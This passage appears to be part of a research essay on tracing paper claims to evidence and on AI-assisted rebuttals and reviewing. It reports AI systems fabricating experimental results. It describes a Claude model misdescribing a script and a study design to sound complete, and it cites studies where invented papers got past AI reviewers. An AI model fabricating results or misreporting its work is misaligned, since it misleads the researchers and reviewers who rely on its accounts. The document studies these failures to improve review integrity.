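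Other systems write the response itself. Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *Paper2Rebuttal* that models often invent experimental results when they do this in one step. Their own system, RebuttalAgent, first splits the reviews into single concerns and checks that it hasn't missed any. It then collects passages from the paper, searches the literature where necessary and writes a plan that the authors can edit. When a concern calls for a new experiment, the plan lists a task instead of a result, and the draft response has the placeholder "[TBD]" where the number should go. This design is good because an author can easily see what is still missing.

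The test measured the quality of the text and did not check whether any experiment took place. Ma and colleagues took reviews of 20 papers from ICLR 2023 and had four language models respond to them, with and without RebuttalAgent's workflow. A judge model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored the responses from 0 to 5 on nine qualities. The workflow raised the average score by 0.38 to 0.57 points, depending on the model, and specificity improved most. Evidence had the lowest score of the nine for every model, with or without the workflow, and never scored above 3.42.

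The system also ran without authors, so the test can't show whether people fill in the placeholders honestly. The benefit of its internal checkers is doubtful too. The paper's text says that removing them lowered the evidence score from 3.39 to 3.33, but its table shows 3.39 both with and without them.

AppliedScientist also runs the missing experiments. An AI agent revised 30 ICLR papers with public code, 25 of which had been rejected. In each of five rounds, it edited the code, ran experiments and rewrote the paper. An AI reviewer with no memory of earlier versions read each new draft. The agent had to keep the paper's central contribution, and recorded a concern as unresolved if answering it would have meant replacing that contribution. A full revision cost about $65 per paper.

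The system resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in execution, such as missing baselines or unclear writing, but only 2 of 18 weaknesses in the idea, such as a lack of novelty. Most concerns about C2 involve execution, so a new run or clearer wording can answer them.

One of the revised papers studies backdoor attacks, in which an attacker plants a trigger that makes a model misbehave. The revision separated the effect of the backdoor from the effect of the trigger covering part of the image. Image quality fell by 76.4% in total, with 30.4 points due to the covering and 46.0 due to the backdoor. The revision also added a detection method with a perfect score, but the AI reviewer objected that the test used only 15 queries. A detector that is right 15 times out of 15 could still have a true success rate of 85%. New evidence can raise new concerns, so the authors should add rows for them.

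The reviewer sees only the manuscript and is instructed not to audit the code, so invented results could satisfy it as well as real ones. The fabrication check wouldn't catch them, because it tests the reviews' claims about the papers, not the new numbers in the papers. The 128 resolved weaknesses therefore show that the system can write a revision that meets an objection, but someone still has to trace the new results to the runs that produced them.

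### Answers with nothing behind them

The same is true of a number in a response, where a deadline adds to the temptation. The agents in Yang and colleagues' tests were far less open about synthetic data when they were under pressure to finish. Each new number should therefore come with a run identifier and a score file. For the over-refusal row, a reviewer should be able to open two 400-row files and count 12 refusals in one and 76 in the other. *Position: Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility* (2026) proposes that authors submit logs, results and evaluation code with the paper, and that reviewers rate how well these materials match the paper. Conferences could apply the same rule to responses.

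Promised experiments are harder to check because they come after the decision. The survey *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) cites an audit of ICLR 2025, where authors made an average of 11.8 commitments per paper in their responses to reviewers. They left about a quarter of these unfulfilled in the final version, and missing experiments were among the most common omissions. Some authors may have run the experiment and left out a disappointing result, which would mislead readers more than not running it.

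A row should stay open until the change is in the paper. *RbtAct* (2026), which uses authors' responses to train a model to write more useful reviews, has a label, "Concrete Revision Performed", that would make a good test for closing a row. It applies only if the authors point to a specific change or artifact they have already added, so a promise such as "We will include this in the final version" doesn't qualify.

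A response can also point to a real section that doesn't answer the concern. Suppose a reviewer asks how often the judge model is wrong, and the authors reply "see Appendix B", which contains the judge's full instructions but no error rate. A busy reviewer may accept this reply because it sounds precise. Authors can avoid this by copying the sentence or number that answers the concern into the map. If the section contains no such sentence or number, they need a different answer.

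An AI system can get the whole mapping of concerns to evidence wrong if it guesses how the study works. Sánchez describes such a case from September 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was helping to prepare the paper on buried evidence. The model produced accurate tables from the result files, but in the same session it misdescribed a script's purpose and wrongly said the paper had no test of questions that require many steps. It also ranked the attacks a hostile reviewer might make, based on a study design it hadn't checked.

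Sánchez noticed inconsistencies and went back to the source documents. The model then wrote, "The tables were real; the fabrications were mine." It added that it had invented the statements to sound complete, but a model's account of its own motives is weak evidence of why it made a mistake. The case is one author's report of one session, and the transcript isn't in the public archive, although reviewers can request it. It can't show how often this happens, but it does show how a map could go wrong, since authors who trusted the list would have prepared answers to criticisms of a study they hadn't run.

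Checking the numbers would not have exposed the mistake. Sánchez's paper has a 420-row ledger that links the measured values in its tables to saved files, and a program confirmed every row. But the ledger covers only numbers and the runs that were excluded, while the model's false statements were about what a script did and how the study worked. If an AI system drafts a concern map, someone who knows the study should check each description of the design against the script or passage behind it before anyone writes a reply.

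## Whether traceability changes review outcomes

Artifact evaluation usually doesn't affect whether a paper is accepted, because most committees start after that decision and can't change it. A claim trace, which links a paper's claims to their evidence, could in principle do more because it can reach reviewers with the manuscript. Yin and colleagues argue that reviewers could then concentrate on the riskiest claims, but they don't measure whether this happens.

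Traces might affect what authors submit, what reviewers notice, which papers a venue accepts, and which papers other researchers later cite or reuse. A change in one of these doesn't guarantee a change in the next.

The best evidence would come from a real conference that gave traces to a random half of its reviewers. In the closest experiment with people, 26 researchers used two interfaces in random order, but they were editing text, not reviewing papers. Tests on AI reviewers are well controlled, though their results may have little bearing on human reviewers. The weakest evidence comes from comparing papers that a conference accepted with papers it rejected, since the two groups differ in many ways.

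### Fabrications that AI reviewers missed

FabScore, the tool that checks papers against their code, found 1,027 fabricated claims in 38 of the 54 Agents4Science papers it examined. AI systems also reviewed these submissions. Chen and colleagues used a judge model to decide whether those reviews raised a concern about each fabricated claim.

| Type of fabrication | Found by FabScore | Also questioned in an AI review |
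|---|---|---|
| Data | 27 | 14 (51.9%) |
| Experiment | 883 | 90 (10.2%) |
| Result | 117 | 38 (32.5%) |
| All | 1,027 | 142 (13.8%) |

The reviewers did worst on experiment fabrication, where the code runs a different procedure from the one in the paper. A paper can misdescribe its procedure without contradicting itself. Of the 49 reviews that questioned at least one fabricated claim, 31 did so because the paper was internally inconsistent, and only 2 because the code didn't match the paper.

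The 13.8% is a rough figure. A review might question a claim for an unrelated reason and still count. On the other hand, objecting to one of many false numbers from the same function gives most of the benefit of objecting to all of them. Chen and colleagues also didn't count problems that the reviewers caught and FabScore missed. Still, someone who read only the paper could not have seen most of the fabrications, which is the problem a claim trace is meant to fix. The auditing agents that Bai and colleagues built also did much better when they could run the code.

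Editors may rate a review highly even if it misses this kind of problem. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, report that AI reviews beat those of well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. The result is more credible because it threatens their own human review service. According to Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’*, King and Worthington generated AI counterparts to 134 human reviews, and former journal editors preferred the AI version in 87% of comparisons. However, the editors saw only ten pairs, and because they were rating the reviews, they could favor a criticism of a paper's method without knowing whether the code uses that method.

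### Raising a concern and recommending acceptance

Even if a trace helps reviewers notice a problem, they may not lower the score. *BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5 to write papers with invented data and no experiments behind them, and three other OpenAI models to review each paper. It counted a paper as accepted if its average rating was at least 7, the cutoff at which these reviewers' acceptance rate on a sample of 200 submissions came closest to ICLR 2025's actual rate of 32%.

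| Tactic in the invented paper | Accepted | At least one reviewer raised an integrity concern |
|---|---|---|
| Extraordinary improvements | 67.0% | 39.5% |
| Comparisons chosen to favour the method | 32.0% | 35.2% |
| Elaborate statistics and promised links to code | 53.5% | 31.8% |
| Polished presentation | 44.0% | 30.6% |
| A proof with a hidden gap | 35.4% | 34.1% |
| All five | 52.0% | 51.7% |

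With a slightly lower cutoff of 6.667, the first tactic reached an acceptance rate of 82%, the figure in the abstract. At either cutoff, the reviewers accepted papers claiming extraordinary improvements far more often than the conference accepted real submissions.

The third tactic matters most for traceability. Papers using it had precise p-values, error bars, tidy tables of settings and links to a "forthcoming" repository that didn't exist. More than half were accepted. The appearance of good record-keeping may therefore persuade a reviewer who never opens the records, so a venue that rewards traces needs someone to follow the links.

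Integrity concerns often had little effect on the models' scores. When o3 raised one, it still gave the paper an acceptance-level score in 26% to 52% of cases, depending on the tactic. The rates for o4-mini were higher, up to 100%, but they are based on only a handful of papers because it raised so few concerns.

Jiang and colleagues then explicitly told the reviewers to look for fabrication in a set of 50 invented papers and 50 real ICLR submissions. The reviewers raised concerns about 86% of papers, up from 57%, but they also accepted 44%, up from 28%. These percentages appear to combine real and invented papers, so some of the extra acceptances may have gone to real ones. Even the best model, o3, flagged 45% of the real papers along with 82% of the invented ones, and GPT-4.1 flagged no papers at all.

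Jiang and colleagues recommend requiring a senior reviewer's approval before a flagged paper is accepted. If o3 did the flagging, nearly half of honest papers would go to a senior reviewer. The rule would work better with traces, because a mismatch between a number and its score file is a much more definite trigger than a model's judgment.

All three reviewing models are well out of date, and none had access to code. Newer models seem to connect criticism and score more closely. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, removed the scores from reviews that two versions of Claude Opus had written of the same 79 papers. GPT-6.1 Sol then rated each paper from the critique alone. It placed 35% to 38% of papers on the accept side based on the older version's critiques, but only 1% based on the newer version's. The newer critiques listed about twice as many weaknesses. Most of the gap remained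 after Guo had them rewritten in neutral language, so tone wasn't the only cause.

But models that find the same problem can still differ on how much it matters. In an example from Guo, four models all found the same discrepancy between the abstract and a later section of an award-winning ICML 2026 paper, but rated the paper 4, 4, 3 and 2 on a scale from 1 to 4.

### Scores that change when the paper doesn't

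Review scores vary even when the same paper is reviewed again, so any effect of traces has to be distinguished from that variation. Voss (2026), in *56.5% Score Drift*, reports an October 2026 study from the University of Auckland in which AI models reviewed 200 ICLR papers ten times each under identical conditions. The most consistent model, GPT-6 Sol, gave the same score all ten times for 56.5% of papers. Two other OpenAI models did so for only about a third.

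Requiring ten identical scores is a demanding test, though. A model that gave each paper its usual score 94.5% of the time would give ten identical scores for only about 57% of papers. Depending on the model, the scores stayed within one point for 91.5% to 100% of papers. Voss considers a one-point change a failure at the most basic task, but human reviewers of the same paper often differ by more than that.

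*Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) reports better consistency on an easier test. Its two most consistent AI reviewers, asked only for a rating, gave different verdicts in two reviews of the same paper in 5% and 6% of cases. Consistency alone has limited value, however, because a reviewer that rates almost every paper favorably will rarely change its verdict. One of these two reviewers rated 99% of the 150 papers "weak accept" or higher.

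AI judges can be much more consistent on individual checks than on overall grades. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), which tests AI agents on open research problems, Claude Opus 5.5 graded each submission four times. Its consistency on individual checks was 93% to 95%, but it gave the same overall grade in all four runs for only 57.7% of submissions. A submission had to pass every check at a given stage, so one changed verdict could change the grade. GPT-6 Astra was slightly less consistent on the checks but gave the same overall grade for 86.5% of submissions, partly because it failed so many of them. A venue that uses AI reviewers with claim traces should probably ask them for a verdict on each claim and leave the overall decision to people.

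Model updates cause larger changes. Guo had two versions of Claude Opus, released in February and September 2026, review 183 randomly chosen ICLR 2027 submissions. The older version placed 62% on the accept side and the newer one 10%. The newer version moved 95 papers from the accept side to the reject side and none the other way. The acceptance rate fell almost as much between two Gemini models, from 68% to 15% on 60 papers. If a conference introduced claim traces in the same year as it updated its AI reviewer, the update could easily hide the effect of the traces or be mistaken for it.

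The two Opus versions ranked papers much more similarly. On another 57 submissions, the percentiles they assigned had a correlation of 0.73, although their acceptance rates differed by 44 percentage points. Studies of traces should therefore compare rankings as well as scores.

Human reviewers vary a great deal too. Across 36,464 ICLR 2027 submissions, Guo found a correlation of only 0.20 between one reviewer's rating and the average of the other two. In a 2021 NeurIPS experiment, independent committees reviewed the same papers. *When Reviews Gate Access* (2026) reports that the second committee reached a different decision on 23% of them, and that about half of the accepted list changed.

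Reviewers also change their scores after authors respond, but this doesn't prove that new evidence persuaded them. Some of the change may come from reviewers bringing their scores into line with what they had already written. Guo cites a 2026 study by Louis and colleagues, who removed the scores from human reviews and estimated from the text what each score should have been. The gap between the estimated and actual scores helped predict how the reviewer would later change the score.

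### Accepted and rejected papers at Agents4Science

FabScore's results also allow a comparison with acceptance decisions. It found at least one fabrication in 16 of the 27 accepted Agents4Science papers (59.3%) and 22 of the 27 rejected ones (81.5%). Chen and colleagues describe this as a negative correlation between fabrication and acceptance. The difference is 22.2 percentage points, and a standard test compares it with the variation expected by chance:

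z = (22/27 − 16/27) / √(p(1 − p)(1/27 + 1/27)) ≈ 1.8

Here p is the share of all 54 papers with a fabrication, 38/54. A z of 1.8 is below the usual significance threshold of 1.96. If fabrication and acceptance were unrelated, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time by this approximation, or about 13% by an exact test, which suits small samples better. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −1 to 46 points, so the data are consistent with anything from no relationship to a very strong one.

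A study would need about 65 papers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 22 points. Agents4Science can't supply them, because Chen and colleagues already used every accepted paper with available code.

Counting claims instead of papers gives a much larger difference, about 42 points. Leaving out the claims that FabScore couldn't settle reduces it to about 27 points, and claims from the same paper aren't independent.

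A larger sample still wouldn't show that reviewers rejected papers because of the fabrications. Nobody assigned fabrications or traces at random, and Chen and colleagues ran FabScore after the decisions. Careless authors may both write weaker papers and check their code less. The more useful finding is that reviewers accepted 16 papers containing at least one fabrication, which needs no significance test.

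### What people do with claim-evidence links

*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) tested claim-evidence links on scientists and engineers at NASA. Each participant edited two drafts of about 300 words that a language model had written about four papers on Mars exploration. One draft compared the papers, and the other defended one of them against likely criticism.

Participants could question the model as they worked. With the ordinary interface, they could click on a citation to see the source passage. PaperTrail split the model's answers into claims, matched them to evidence in the papers, and marked both unsupported claims and relevant points the model had left out. Each participant used both interfaces, one for each draft, in random order.

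| Measure | Ordinary citations | PaperTrail | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 | 0.015 |
| Similarity of final text to the draft (1 = no edits) | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.313 |
| Confidence in the result (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 | 0.525 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 | 0.026 |

The links made people trust the model less, but people kept about as much of its text as before. Martin-Boyle and colleagues conclude that lower trust alone doesn't change behaviour, and suggest that the extra information cluttered the interface and took time people needed for editing. The same could happen at conferences, where reviewers are also short of time.

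The result is weaker evidence against claim traces than it seems, because the similarity score counts changed words rather than corrected errors. Someone who checks a sentence and finds it correct should leave it alone, and someone who corrects a false 94% to 89% changes only one number. The study could therefore have missed the main benefit of a trace. With 26 people, it could also reliably detect only fairly large effects.

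Martin-Boyle and colleagues excluded 12 of their 38 participants. Some had rushed through the tasks without using the interface, some had typed gibberish, and others had given up on features that loaded slowly. Those exclusions are sensible in a study of how the links affect people who use them. But a conference can't exclude its hurried reviewers, so the average effect there would probably be smaller.

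The small test of FactReview was more encouraging because graduate students found more of the known problems when they had its report. Counting problems found is closer to what matters in review, but the report included verdicts as well as links. Neither study measured whether people would have rejected a flawed paper.

### Submissions, citations and reuse

Authors seem willing to submit artifacts even when doing so can't affect acceptance. The share of accepted papers with artifacts was far higher at PLDI in 2020 than at the conference that had the first artifact evaluation committee in 2011, but much else changed in between, so the increase can't all be due to the badges.

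Authors may hesitate more over a scope statement, since it shows reviewers exactly where the evidence is weak. Guo tested something similar with AI reviewers by deleting either the statements of limitations and negative results or the same amount of background text from 21 public papers. Removing the limitations lowered the papers' percentiles by about one point on average, a difference small enough to be chance. At the upper end of the 95% intervals, stating limitations lowers a paper's percentile by less than one point. Authors therefore have little reason to hide limitations from these models, but human reviewers might react differently.

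Citations are a poor measure of whether claim-to-evidence traces improve reviewing. *PaperScorer* (2026) compares a trained model's acceptance scores for 678 ICLR 2025 papers with the papers' later citations. The correlation was about 0.25, roughly the same as for human review scores. Review scores therefore explain only around 6% of the variance in citation rank, so a modest improvement in reviewing would hardly show up in citations.

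Comparing papers with and without badges is also misleading because authors choose whether to apply. A group that maintains popular software is more likely both to seek a badge and to be cited, even if no reader notices the badge. Reuse is closer to the purpose of badges than citations are, but it is harder to count, and a badge does not guarantee it.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would have reviewers assess the same papers with and without claim traces. Each paper should come in three versions, which the refusal study can illustrate:

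- In the sound version, the trained model refuses 94% of the prompts and the score file agrees.
- In the version with a wrong number, the scoring script has dropped some long answers, so the paper reports 94% instead of 89.3%.
- In the version with an invalid measurement, the rubric counts any apology as a refusal, so the 94% is misleading even though every number matches its file.

Traces should help reviewers catch wrong numbers. They might make invalid measurements harder to catch if a reviewer sees a complete set of links and assumes that the study is sound. An experiment that planted only wrong numbers would overstate how much traces help reviewers.

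Both groups of reviewers should get the same repository, so that the experiment doesn't measure the benefit of having code. One group should also get a table that links each claim to its source file and command. Each reviewer should see only one version of a paper, and the organisers should record whether reviewers open the links, whether they report the error planted in the paper and what score they give. The experiment has to run outside normal review, because nobody should plant errors in papers that a conference might publish.

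The number of papers required depends on the outcome. For an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance level, it is roughly

n = 7.84 × v / d²

Here d is the size of the effect, and v is the variance of the difference between two assessments of the same paper, one with the trace and one without. Three sources give rough values for v:

- For reporting a planted error, one can borrow the 14% rate at which AI reviews questioned fabrications and suppose that traces raise it to 30%. This gives v ≈ 0.33.
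- For ratings, the spread of ICLR 2027 scores and the correlation of 0.20 that Guo reports give v ≈ 0.79 on the four-point scale.
- For decisions, the 23% of cases in which the NeurIPS committees disagreed gives v ≈ 0.23.

| Outcome | Effect to detect | Papers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer reports the planted error | From 14% to 30% | About 100 |
| Average rating | 0.2 points | About 155 |
| Average rating | 0.1 points | About 620 |
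| Acceptance | 10 percentage points | About 180 |
| Acceptance | 5 percentage points | About 720 |

Each paper needs two reviews in the first three rows and two full committees in the last two. With three reviewers per committee, 720 papers would require 4,320 reviews. These numbers apply to each type of planted error separately. For ratings, using the same papers in both conditions saves only about 15%, because two reviewers of the same paper agree so little.

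A study at a real conference with a fixed number of places should measure whether papers with planted errors lose their places to sound ones. Overall acceptance would not show an effect, because the conference would accept the same number of papers with or without traces.

Conferences have run experiments on this scale. ICLR 2025 offered AI feedback on more than 20,000 randomly selected reviews. At ICML 2026, which had over 24,000 papers, the organisers randomly assigned some reviewers to a policy that banned language models and others to one that allowed limited use. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) reports that the assigned policy had almost no effect on decisions, scores or reviewers' confidence. However, in a survey afterwards, 22.5% of those under the ban said they had used a language model anyway, which would have made the two groups more alike.

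A trial of traces would face the opposite problem, because some reviewers would ignore the traces they receive. If only half of them opened the trace, and it helped only those who did, the average effect would be half as large and the trial would need about four times as many papers to detect it. This is a good reason to start with 100 papers and a planted error, where the effect should be easiest to see, before recruiting thousands of reviewers.

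The same experiment on AI reviewers would be cheap. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* puts the cost of its 23,652 reviews at about $1,380, or 5.8 cents each. At that price, reviewing each of 720 papers twice would cost about $84, though reading the traces and repositories would add to that. The organisers should fix the model version and publish their analysis plan in advance, as Guo did for tests against the ICLR 2027 decisions due on 16 December. They would also have to repeat the experiment after each model update, since a newer version might use the traces differently.
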